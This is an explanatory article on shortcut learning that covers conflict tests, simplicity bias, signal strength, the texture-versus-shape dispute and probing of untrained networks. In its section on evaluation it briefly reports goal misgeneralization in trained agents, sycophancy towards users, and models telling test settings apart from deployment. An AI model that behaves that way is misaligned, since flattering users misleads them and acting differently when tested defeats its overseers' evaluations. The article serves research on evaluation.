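# Predicting which spurious cue a neural network adopts from feature availability and simplicity

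## What it means for a network to choose between cues

Supervised classification builds a program that sorts inputs into categories. Developers collect examples, label each one correctly, and train a neural network on them. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights, that start at random values. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the network's answers match the labels more often. The developers then check accuracy on a test set, usually a random sample of the same collection that they kept out of training.

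That procedure does not determine which property of the input the network uses. A *cue* is any property that could be used to predict the label (most papers say "feature"), and real data usually contain several. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

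Researchers often write that a network "chooses" or "prefers" a cue, meaning that training produced weights that make its answers depend on that cue more than on the others.

### A conflict test worked through

Suppose a designer wants a network to tell circles from squares. The training set contains 1,000 red circles labelled A and 1,000 green squares labelled B. Shape is the *intended cue*, the one the designer wants the network to use. Colour is a *spurious cue*, meaning that it predicts the label in training but may not do so in deployment. A network that relies on a spurious cue has learned a *shortcut*. A *confounded training set* is one in which two cues predict the same label for all, or nearly all, of the examples.

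Testing the network on held-out red circles and green squares cannot show which cue it follows, because both rules give the same answer on all of them. The designer needs a *conflict test*, made of inputs on which the cues disagree, which here are green circles and red squares. A network that follows shape will call a green circle A and a red square B, and one that follows colour will do the reverse. With 100 objects of each kind, four imaginary networks might answer as follows.

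| Network | 100 green circles | 100 red squares | Answers that fit colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows colour | 3 A, 97 B | 96 A, 4 B | 193 of 200 |
| Follows shape | 98 A, 2 B | 5 A, 95 B | 7 of 200 |
| Mixes the two | 45 A, 55 B | 62 A, 38 B | 117 of 200 |
| Answers A to anything red or round | 100 A, 0 B | 100 A, 0 B | 100 of 200 |

All four could have perfect accuracy on the training data. The last row is a reason to report the two groups separately, because its total looks like an even split between colour and shape even though the network applies one consistent rule that combines them.

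Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with pictures of stars and moons. In their training set, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network, in which every pixel feeds every unit of the first layer, accurately classified new pictures laid out the same way. When the researchers removed the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position rather than shape. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: shape, position and, because the moons were smaller, the number of white pixels.

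People would normally use shape. Position is arguably easier for a network that receives raw pixels. It can add up the brightness in two corners and subtract the brightness in the other two, and the sign of the result gives the answer. Which cue is easier depends on the network as well as the picture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors at every position, could not have taken this shortcut.

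Conflict tests can mislead when the cues are badly made, because a network won't choose a cue too faint to make out, even if it would choose a clear version. The standard image test pairs the shape of one category with the surface texture of another, and measures "shape bias" as shape answers divided by the total of shape and texture answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%, although the first hardly recognises either cue. People also struggled with the images. When volunteers had to name the texture, agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

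Even a well-made conflict test measures only which cue dominates when the cues disagree. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from how much a network depends on each cue to recognize ordinary images. Researchers study that dependence by blurring or distorting one cue and recording the loss of accuracy, and the two methods may give different results.

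### The terms of the prediction

*Predictivity* is how often a cue alone gives the correct training label. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, codes the two labels as −1 and +1 and defines predictivity as the fraction of examples on which the cue's sign matches the label. In the invented training set, colour and shape both have a predictivity of 1. If the designer repainted 100 of the 2,000 objects in the other colour, colour's predictivity would drop to 0.95 and shape's would stay at 1.

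A difference of that kind matters because shortcuts arise in two situations that need different explanations. In one, the spurious cue carries information that the intended cue lacks. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define a spurious feature as one that provides extra information about the target during training but not in deployment. Their model predicted which of two search algorithms would do better on a problem. It explained 85% of the variation on ordinary test problems, but only 23% after they stretched the problems' numerical scale in a way that left both algorithms' behaviour unchanged.

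The other situation is a tie, in which the label statistics favour neither cue. Colour in the invented example would not meet Tanaka and colleagues' definition, because shape alone settles every label. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. The outcome of a tie must depend on the form of the cues, the network or the training process.

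*Availability*, which is part of that remainder, is how easily a network can extract and use a cue, apart from how well the cue predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term for the factors that make a network use a cue more than a purely statistical account would predict. Researchers have to set or measure availability separately from which cue the network ends up using. Otherwise the explanation would be circular and couldn't predict the network's choice. Hermann and colleagues build artificial data in which they can enlarge one cue's signal or pass it through extra layers of transformation. Paren lengthens the string of bits that the network must decode.

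*Reliance* is the degree to which a trained network's decisions follow a given cue. To measure it, Hermann and colleagues test the network on 900 points spread evenly over all combinations of two cues, then subtract its alignment with the intended cue from its alignment with the shortcut. The resulting score lies between −1 and +1. They compare it with the score of a statistically optimal classifier, because some use of a correlated cue can be justified.

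*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions of the input over complex ones that fit the data equally well. Using it to predict which cue a network adopts requires a definition of "simple", and Paren finds no consensus on one. One definition is the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes by a cue. Others use how slowly the function varies across inputs, or how small a network can learn it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) uses *description length*, the number of bits needed to state a predictor plus the bits needed to correct its errors on the data. Paren expects such measures to correlate highly outside specially constructed functions. Even if they do, finding out which measure predicts better requires cases where their predictions differ.

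Another definition of simplicity uses a *probe*. For each input, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called its activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on those activations while keeping the network fixed. *Linear decodability* is how accurately a linear classifier can read a cue from the activations. It measures what information is present in an easily readable form, but the network's answers may not depend on that information.

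Which cue a network adopts also depends partly on chance. The *random seed* is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. D'Amour and colleagues found that training procedures that differ only in the seed can produce models with different shortcuts. A forecast of "colour" for the invented example is therefore best read as a claim about most runs, and a careful forecast would give the proportion of runs expected to adopt colour.

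### Why evaluators want a forecast

Confounded training sets can have more serious consequences for people who test AI systems before release. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a 2026 study of language models, gives the example of a classifier meant to detect sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. If every sycophantic reply in the training data went to a user who was seeking validation, the classifier might learn to recognise such users and miss sycophancy towards anyone else. The study's simplest experiment has the same structure as the circles and squares. A language model was trained to separate Spanish-language code from English prose. When it was then given Spanish prose and English code, it classified them by language.

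In a related failure, *goal misgeneralization*, a trained agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations because that goal fitted its training as well as the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with rewards for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Another of their agents, in a maze, followed an object's colour rather than its shape.

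The word "competently" in the definition excludes agents that merely get stuck, which is a different kind of failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, require that the system still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting and that its behaviour fit some other goal. Their definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally, and it also covers systems that were not trained by reward.

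A classifier that follows colour is a small case of this problem. Two rules fit the training data equally well, and the network learns the unintended one. The comparison is limited because a classifier does not plan, and Langosco and colleagues note that in supervised learning it is hard to separate a failure of capability from a failure of goal. But training a classifier takes little enough compute to repeat hundreds of times, so it is a reasonable way to test whether anyone can predict the outcome.

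A good forecast would save work by helping evaluators decide which cues to test first. Each candidate cue needs its own conflict test, with inputs on which that cue and the intended one disagree, and such inputs are often scarce because the training data were confounded. There is also no limit to the number of candidates, so nobody can test them all. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem for testing, which is that it is increasingly common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment.

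### What counts as a prediction

It is easy to explain why a network used colour after seeing the result of the conflict test. A prediction must come before that test, use properties that can be measured without it, and be scored on cases that were not used to develop the prediction.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) set a strict version of the problem for agents in mazes, which is to predict, from a description of the training alone, how often an agent will go to each of two objects it has not met together before. They fit their method on some agents and score it on others. They also test it on kinds of training that the fitting data did not include, for example by fitting on agents trained in one stage and predicting the behaviour of agents trained in two. The second test is harder and is a better guide to how useful the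 method would be in practice, where a new system is rarely a close copy of the last.

A forecast can also be made after the network has been trained. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted all the training data. One accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires them to be properly nested. The researchers used the networks' internal activity on ordinary strings to predict which rule each network would follow on strings where the rules disagree. This meets the standard, although the network still has to be trained first.

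A forecast should be more accurate than a simple baseline, no matter when it is made. With two cues, a random guess is right half the time. If networks adopt colour in 90% of the comparisons in a collection, always predicting colour is right 90% of the time without measuring anything.

All of this concerns predicting which of several listed cues a network will adopt. Finding a cue that nobody has listed is a different task, and Li and colleagues found one by accident. Besides the networks that counted and those that checked nesting, a small group accepted any conflict string that began with an opening parenthesis. If Li and colleagues had only counted these networks' answers, the networks would have seemed to follow a mixture of the two expected rules. A list of every cue that fits the training data would also have missed this one, since it wrongly accepts half of the strings that should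 be rejected. These networks were almost perfect on ordinary strings and relied on the first symbol only when the two rules disagreed.

Some methods look for suspicious cues directly. *UNMASK* (2026) screens each candidate cue in a text classifier using training examples that contain the cue but have a different label from the one it usually accompanies. If the classifier still predicts the usual label for these examples more often than it does when the cue is absent, the candidate goes on to further checks. This screen cannot be used on a fully confounded training set, such as the circles and squares with no red squares, because it contains no such examples.

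## Colour, shape and texture: what the rankings show and what produces them

The easiest way to predict which cue a network will adopt would be to apply one fixed ranking of cue types, such as colour above shape, to every dataset. Researchers have found such rankings that hold across several types of network and many random seeds. Whether a ranking also holds on new data depends on what produces it. Two possible explanations are differences in the cues' simplicity and in the strength of their signals.

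### Several cues that all fit

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, extended the circles-and-squares design to more than two cues. They named their version after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which measures whether a person can switch between rules for sorting cards. Each cue has the same number of values, L, and the values always change together in the training set. With three classes, every image in class 1 might show a small white square, every image in class 2 a medium red ellipse and every image in class 3 a large green triangle. A network can get every label right from size, shape or colour alone, so all three cues have a predictivity of 1.

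The test set contains every combination of values. To score a network f on cue k, Scimeca and colleagues measure how often its answer matches the value of that cue:

acc_k(f) = (1 / L^K) × Σ Pr[f(X) = i_k]

Here K is the number of cues, the sum runs over all L^K combinations, X is a random image with the given combination, and i_k is the value of cue k in that image. The score is called the *unbiased accuracy* because every combination counts equally. A network that follows colour perfectly scores 1 on colour and 1/L on shape, since shape agrees with colour in one of every L combinations. No network can score 1 on two cues. With four cues and three values each, there are 81 combinations, and only three of them appear in training.

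Scimeca and colleagues applied the design to two image datasets, DSprites and UTKFace. DSprites contains small synthetic pictures of a single shape on a black background, to which the researchers added four colours. The competing cues were colour, scale, shape and orientation, with three values each, while position varied at random. The researchers merged orientations that look identical, such as those of a square before and after a 90-degree turn. UTKFace has 33,488 photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. They reduced each of these labels to two values.

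The experiments used three kinds of network: a fully connected network with five hidden layers; ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network; and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how to combine information from them. The experiments repeated the training ten times with different initial weights.

On DSprites, all three kinds of network relied most on colour, with an unbiased accuracy near 100% for that cue. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33% on the other cues, which is chance. ResNet20 also picked up scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The full ranking of the four cues in this experiment therefore comes from ResNet20 alone.

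On UTKFace no cue dominated to the same degree, but all three kinds of network used ethnicity most, then gender, then age. The fully connected network's results varied somewhat more from run to run, but the order was the same. Scimeca and colleagues see a parallel with DSprites, because skin colour helps distinguish the ethnicity labels.

They then let the winning cue vary at random, so that it no longer predicted the label, and trained again. The networks then favoured scale on DSprites and gender on UTKFace, and the remaining cues kept their order. If developers remove one shortcut from a training set, an evaluator could therefore use a ranking from the original data to make a reasonable guess about which listed cue will replace it.

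No single labelled cue accounted for the face networks' perfect accuracy on the confounded images. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. This is plausible because faces differ in many ways, but the scores alone do not establish it. A network that took a majority vote of ethnicity, gender and age would also be perfect on the confounded images, where all three agree, and would score 75% on each cue across the eight combinations of labels. Comparing answers within each combination would distinguish the two explanations, because a majority vote gives the same answer for every face with the same three labels, while an unlabelled cue would make the answers vary.

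### The argument from simplicity

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the ranking to the simplicity of the cues. In their account, a simple function can compute a simple cue, and simple functions take up more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to end at one of them.

*Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of symbols. A very short program can produce a thousand alternating zeros and ones, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of results can produce a thousand coin tosses. The Kolmogorov complexity of a cue is the length of the shortest program that computes the cue's value correctly for nearly all the training images.

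No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so Scimeca and colleagues used the number of parameters in a network as a substitute. They trained ResNet20 networks of different widths to recognise one DSprites cue at a time and recorded the smallest network that misclassified less than 1% of the training images. The table compares these sizes with the order of the cues by preference and by *basin of attraction*, the region of weight space from which training leads to a given cue.

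| Cue | Parameters needed | Place in ResNet20's preference | Place by basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

Even the largest network Scimeca and colleagues tried did not reach the target for orientation. The complexity order matches the preference order exactly. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, since a random ordering of four cues would match about 4% of the time. They made these estimates only for DSprites, so the preference order on faces has not been checked this way.

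The parameter count also depends on the family of networks, so a different family might need fewer parameters for shape than for scale. Similarly, position in the pictures of stars and moons was an easy cue for only one kind of network.

The second step, that simple functions occupy large regions of weight space, comes from Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They asked how often a network with random weights computes each possible function. Their main example has seven binary inputs and one binary output, which gives 128 possible input combinations and 2^128 possible functions. The network can express almost all of these functions. They drew up to ten billion random sets of weights and counted the resulting functions.

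Some functions appeared many times, whereas practically none would have appeared twice if all functions were equally likely. A curve fitted to the counts implies that probabilities range over about 39 orders of magnitude. The most frequent functions all had output tables that compress well, and more frequent functions also tended to have shorter logical formulas. A four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 photographs showed a similar relationship under a different measure of complexity.

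They connect these counts to a general bound:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. Every increase of 1/a in K(f) halves the maximum probability. If the rule that turns weights into functions is itself easy to describe, every frequent function has a short description, because one can list the functions the rule produces and give the shortest code words to the most frequent. A function without a short description must therefore be rare.

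The bound is a maximum, so it does not prove that networks favour simple functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues state that it describes the form a bias takes if there is one, and that the evidence for a bias comes from the counts. The bound also does not turn the parameter counts in the table into odds, because Scimeca and colleagues have no values for a and b. They can predict that colour beats scale, but not in what proportion of runs.

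The last step is the least secure, because training adjusts weights step by step, using gradient descent, rather than picking them at random. Valle Pérez and colleagues have to assume that gradient descent samples almost uniformly from the weights that fit the training data. They tested this assumption on their small network with two variants of gradient descent. Training found each function about as often as they estimated random sampling would, with some scatter.

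Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found that the assumption works better with more data. They used networks whose weights could only be −1 or +1, which let them estimate how many weight settings fit the training images and how well those settings did on new ones. With 30 handwritten training digits, a typical random setting that fitted all of them classified 28.5% of new digits correctly, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent on the same basic network. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap shrank in most comparisons as the data grew, although in a few it widened slightly between 300 and 600 images.

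With little data, gradient descent finds much better solutions than volume alone would predict. However, Pakman and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary test images, not which of two equally predictive cues a network adopts. More data rule out functions that fit neither cue, but when colour and shape are fully confounded, more data cannot rule out either one. Their result therefore cannot show how much of the preference for colour comes from volume and how much from gradient descent.

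In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think training probably does not sample from all well-fitting weights in proportion to their volume. They endorse a weaker claim, that volume determines which low-error region training ends in but not where it ends within that region. This claim is not straightforward to apply to cues, because networks that follow colour and networks that follow orientation need not lie in separate regions. Scimeca and colleagues found curved paths through weight space that connect one kind to the other, along which training error stays close to zero.

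Those paths give some support to the idea that colour solutions are more abundant. Networks along the path from colour to orientation followed colour for most of it and switched to orientation near the end. On faces, networks along the path from ethnicity to gender followed ethnicity for more of it than gender.

The basin sizes are the most direct evidence on volume. To get a network that followed an unpopular cue such as orientation, Scimeca and colleagues trained it on all combinations with orientation as the label. They then moved its weights a given distance in a random direction, trained it again on the confounded set, and checked whether it still followed orientation. They measured the basin's size as the largest move after which it did. Networks that started near a colour solution returned to colour even after large moves, while networks that started near other solutions gradually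 switched to colour.

As the table shows, shape had a larger basin than scale, although scale was simpler and ResNet20 used it more. If simplicity works by making solutions abundant, scale should have ranked second in basin size too. On faces, basin size followed the order of preference, but the retrained networks did not settle clearly on any cue.

The mismatch may come from how the regions were measured, because distance is a poor guide to volume when there are many weights. In a space with 100,000 dimensions, a ball with a radius just 1% larger has about 10^432 times the volume. Real regions are also not balls, and Scherlis and Belrose found that estimating a region's volume from its width in random directions almost always gives far too small a figure, because the estimate misses the few directions in which the region is very wide. This equally weakens the evidence against the simplicity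 account from shape and scale and the evidence for it from the cues whose basins came out in the expected order.

### Counting pixels

Wolff and Wolff (2022) argue in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* that a convolutional network (CNN) uses whichever cue has the stronger and less noisy signal, and has no preference for colour, shape or texture as such.

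The researchers drew ten cues: a triangle, a square, a plus sign, three textures, and circles in four colours. Each of the 45 possible pairs formed a class, whose images showed both cues on a black background. They divided these classes into nine training sets of five, with every cue appearing in exactly one class per set. In one set, for example, the plus sign might belong to class 1 and the blue circle to class 2. After training ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on a set, they tested it on all 45 pairs, including a plus sign with a blue circle. They measured the preference for a cue as the share of test images containing it that the network assigned to that cue's class.

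The networks preferred a cue more when it occupied more pixels. Wolff and Wolff made one shape, one texture and one colour large, another of each small, and the rest medium. When they swapped the sizes of the large and small cues, the order of preference reversed. Within a size group, the networks did not consistently prefer one type of cue.

They then kept the pixel count fixed and made a cue noisier. Varying the hue of the blue circle from image to image reduced the preference for it, and the more the hue varied, the lower the preference. Shifting the blue circle's colour towards green reduced the preference for both the blue and the green circle, because they became harder to tell apart. Leaving the blue circle out of some of its class's training images also reduced it. The researchers summarise all this in a formula:

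Preference = Signal (pixel count) − Noise (deviation + overlap + predictivity)

Deviation is how much a cue varies within its class, and overlap is how much it resembles a cue of another class. The formula lists influences but can't be used to calculate a score, because it has no weights or units. For example, it doesn't specify how many pixels offset a given variation in hue. Taken literally, the last term has the wrong sign, since a lack of predictivity acts as noise. The formula also doesn't convert a difference between two scores into a probability that the network adopts one cue over the other.

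The missing weights matter in a case that Wolff and Wolff examined. Earlier researchers had added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a position that indicated the class. Networks trained on these images relied on the pixel, and without it their accuracy fell from 100% to 13%, close to chance. A digit covers far more than one pixel, so based on signal alone, the networks should have used the digit. Wolff and Wolff attribute the result to deviation, because people write the same digit in many ways while the pixel never changes. When they trained new networks on digits that closely resembled the average for their class, the networks used the digits and ignored the pixel. Deviation can explain both results, but without the weights, nobody could have used the formula to calculate in advance how similar the digits had to be.

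Counting the pixels for each cue is also harder when both cues belong to the same object. The plus sign and the blue circle in Wolff and Wolff's images are separate objects, but a red square in DSprites has one set of pixels that carries both its colour and its shape. One could argue that every pixel of the square reveals its colour, while only those near the edge distinguish it from an ellipse. If so, the signal account also predicts that colour beats shape. The two explanations are then hard to separate, because a very small network can learn a cue that is present in every pixel.

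The availability and simplicity accounts would predict different cues if a complex cue covered many pixels and a simple one covered few. The experiment that added a pixel to images of digits is close to this case, and the network relied on the pixel until the digits became nearly uniform. However, making the digits uniform also made them simpler to learn, so the result is consistent with both accounts.

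### The dispute over texture

The best-known claim about cue preference is that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, rely more on texture than on shape. Most of the later debate has been about whether the test images were fair. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the claim in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface of another, to make pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network.

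In the original paper, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images gave 81% shape answers. They concluded that the preference for texture came from the training data and was not a fixed property of convolutional networks.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, supported that conclusion by training networks directly on images with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the label. One set of images showed large letters made of small copies of another letter, so shape and texture differed only in scale. Networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so convolutional networks have no general difficulty with shape.

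The same collection of photographs can produce a preference for texture or for shape, depending on how developers crop and distort them. Developers commonly train on random crops of each photograph, which often cut off part of the object's outline. Cropping from the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape answers from 19.5% to 28.4%. Adding colour distortion, blur and noise, keeping more of each image and training for longer raised them to 62.2%, but reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs somewhat. Replacing convolution with another mechanism had little effect.

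Wolff and Wolff changed the test images rather than the network. Style transfer had covered the whole picture with texture, including the background, while the shape occupied only part of it. They replaced the background with white and then shrank the object, reasoning that shrinking reduces a texture's area faster than a shape's outline. Shape bias, by the standard measure, rose from 21% to 66% with the background removed, and to 88% when the object was then shrunk to half size.

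Kim and colleagues objected to that measure because it leaves out answers that match neither cue. Multiplying Wolff and Wolff's percentages by the share of images for which the network's answer matched either cue converts them to percentages of all images.

| Test images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 52% | 21% |
| Background removed | 44% | 22% | 66% |
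| Background removed, half size | 50% | 7% | 88% |
| Background removed, quarter size | 38% | 5% | 89% |

The change is real for the first two modifications, because the network named the shape far more often and did not just name the texture less often. At quarter size it named both less often, so the small rise in the standard measure is misleading. Removing the background also makes the outline stand out more, so the experiment strengthened the shape cue as well as weakening the texture cue. The same trained network still appears to prefer texture or shape depending on how much of each the test images contain.

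Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) further object, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, that the "textures" in the original images also contained colours and pieces of outline, so a network that gave the texture answer may have been responding to small shapes. They also point out that people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which might have encouraged them to think about shape.

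Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs, rather than using images with conflicting cues. They disrupted local shape by cutting each image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffling the pieces, and overall shape by doing the same with a 3-by-3 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the image to grey. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names. The table shows the share of original accuracy that remained.

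| | Local shape disrupted | Overall shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 28% | 83% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 62% | 94% | 87% | 95% |

By this test, both the network and people depend mainly on local shape, but people depend on it much less. The two ResNet50 rows have the same architecture, so the difference between them comes from training. Modern training did not help every architecture. EfficientNet and MobileNet, two families of efficient networks, still kept only 24% and 22% of their accuracy without local shape.

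The two treatments differ in strength, so the percentages do not compare shape with texture fairly. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling left about 18% of the shape, and a network should lose more accuracy when it loses more of a cue. The difference in strength is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because smoothing with a blur, which removed more texture, gave broadly similar results in their other experiments. Shuffling also creates artificial edges, which caused some of the drop in performance, though the loss of shape caused more. When the researchers drew only the edges of an 8-by-8 grid over the intact images, basic ResNet50 scored 0.54, against 0.07 when they shuffled the pieces.

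### Whether an order carries over to new data

The most useful part of Burgert and colleagues' work for forecasting is a comparison of subject areas. They trained ResNet50 with the same basic method on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images. Networks for everyday photographs lost the most performance when local shape was disrupted. Most of the medical networks depended heavily on colour, which often distinguishes stained tissue or skin conditions. Networks for satellite or aerial images, where fields and residential areas have characteristic surfaces but no standard outline, depended more on texture than networks in the other two areas. They also relied on colour.

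Which cues matter also varies within an area. Among medical images, smoothing the texture reduced accuracy moderately for tissue and blood cells but had little effect for the retina and the skin. Colour could not matter for chest X-rays, which are grey. Within ImageNet, the network relied on local shape more than on texture in 88% of the categories, but the exceptions included corn, zebras and stone walls. A rule that ranked shape first would therefore be right for most everyday photographs but would fail on a collection of building materials.

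These orders differ from the one on DSprites partly because Scimeca and colleagues made every cue equally predictive, whereas in real collections some cues predict the label better than others. Colour is a weak predictor of whether a photograph shows a chair, so it is not surprising that basic ResNet50 lost only 8% of its accuracy when colour was removed. Even so, it would be wrong to apply the "colour first" order from DSprites to photographs.

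A ranking by cue name does not carry over to a new dataset, because the same name refers to different things in different datasets. "Colour" in DSprites is a single hue that fills the object, while in a medical image it may be a faint stain in a few cells. Wolff and Wolff could reverse a ranking just by changing sizes, with the cue names unchanged. A ranking holds up well when only the seed changes, and fairly well when the architecture changes or the top cue is removed.

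A cue's pixel coverage, variability and complexity are better candidates for a general forecast than whether it is a colour, shape or texture, because an evaluator can measure them again on each new dataset. Coverage and variability are fairly easy to measure when the cue is a separate object. Complexity is harder, because finding the smallest network that can learn shape requires images in which shape varies independently of colour. Otherwise the network could learn colour instead. A conflict test requires the same images. For a single classifier, running the conflict test would be quicker, and an estimate of complexity saves work only if it stays valid for many classifiers that use similar images.

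## What the untrained network and early training reveal

Estimating a cue's complexity by finding the smallest network that can learn it takes many training runs. Examining the network at its random initial weights takes much less computation. Learning speed can also help predict which cue the network will adopt, whether measured on each cue alone or during the first passes through the confounded data.

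### Reading a cue from random weights

The predictions of a network with random weights are useless, but its activations still depend on the input. Each unit in the first layer adds up pixel values with random weights, so a red object and a green one produce different totals. Later layers scramble these differences but preserve some of them, so a linear probe can often distinguish the values of a cue from the activations.

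To rank candidate cues in this way, an evaluator would:

1. Create the network with random weights and freeze it.
2. Run images through it in which the candidate cues vary independently, and record the activations of one layer, usually near the output.
3. Label every image with the value of each cue and train a separate linear probe for each cue.
4. Measure each probe's accuracy on new images and predict that the network will adopt the cue with the highest accuracy.

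Like estimates of complexity, the procedure needs the same images as a conflict test, so it saves only the training of the network. The ranking also leaves out any cue that nobody has labelled.

The prediction may work because a network can learn to use an easily readable cue almost immediately by adjusting its last layer, whereas it can use other cues only after its earlier layers change.

### Colour, shape and texture before and after training

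In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested the idea on a synthetic dataset called Trifeature. Each image contains one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. They used ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older convolutional network that ends in several fully connected layers.

In untrained ResNet-50 and AlexNet, colour was the most decodable cue, followed by shape and then texture, and probes decoded all three above chance. They decoded colour perfectly from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Accuracy fell in AlexNet's fully connected layers, but the order of the cues did not change.

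The scores depend heavily on the network. In a second dataset, of large letters made of small ones, probes on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with about 25% for ResNet-50. Chance was 4.3%. Evaluators should therefore compare cues only within the same layer of the same network.

Hermann and Lampinen then trained the networks on images in which two cues always agreed and the third varied independently. One training set paired shape with colour, and another paired shape with texture. They fitted new probes to the trained networks, again using images in which the cues varied independently. As before training, colour was more decodable than shape, and shape more than texture, in both AlexNet and ResNet-50.

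Training sometimes made the losing cue less decodable than it had been in the untrained network. This happened to shape in both networks when it was paired with colour, and to texture in AlexNet's last convolutional layer when it was paired with shape. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify by a single cue, that cue always became more decodable unless its decoding accuracy was already 100%. The networks that became worse at encoding the losing cue therefore probably made little use of it.

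The match between the two orders is encouraging, but it is based on only two comparisons between cues, and random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. The second architecture adds less evidence than a new pair of cues would, because it was given the same kinds of images. Hermann and Lampinen also measured only what probes could decode from these image networks, not which cue determined the networks' answers.

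In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) criticise earlier work for leaving out this link to test performance. They trained one copy of a network on clean images, where the spurious cue did not predict the label, and another on skewed images, where it nearly always did. To see whether the skewed copy's lower layers had lost the intended cue, they joined those layers to upper layers trained on clean images. If the combined network made more errors than the clean one, the lower layers no longer supplied the intended cue in a usable form.

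Suppression of the intended cue, mainly in the deeper layers, reduced accuracy in three convolutional architectures and a vision transformer. Shallow layers contributed more by encoding the spurious cue. How the encoding was spread across layers depended mostly on the dataset and architecture, so probably no single layer is always best to probe.

### A cue that no weighted sum can read

Hermann and Lampinen did measure behaviour in a simpler experiment that set a linear cue against an *XOR* (exclusive or) cue, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

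| First input | Second input | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither input alone predicts XOR, which is 1 half the time whatever that input's value. A linear classifier that uses both inputs can't compute XOR either. It computes w₁a + w₂b + c from inputs a and b, and outputs 1 if the result is positive. To match the first and last rows of the table, both c and w₁ + w₂ + c must be negative, so their total, w₁ + w₂ + 2c, is negative. To match the middle rows, w₁ + c and w₂ + c must be positive, which makes the same total positive. No weights can meet both conditions, so a network needs at least one hidden layer to compute XOR.

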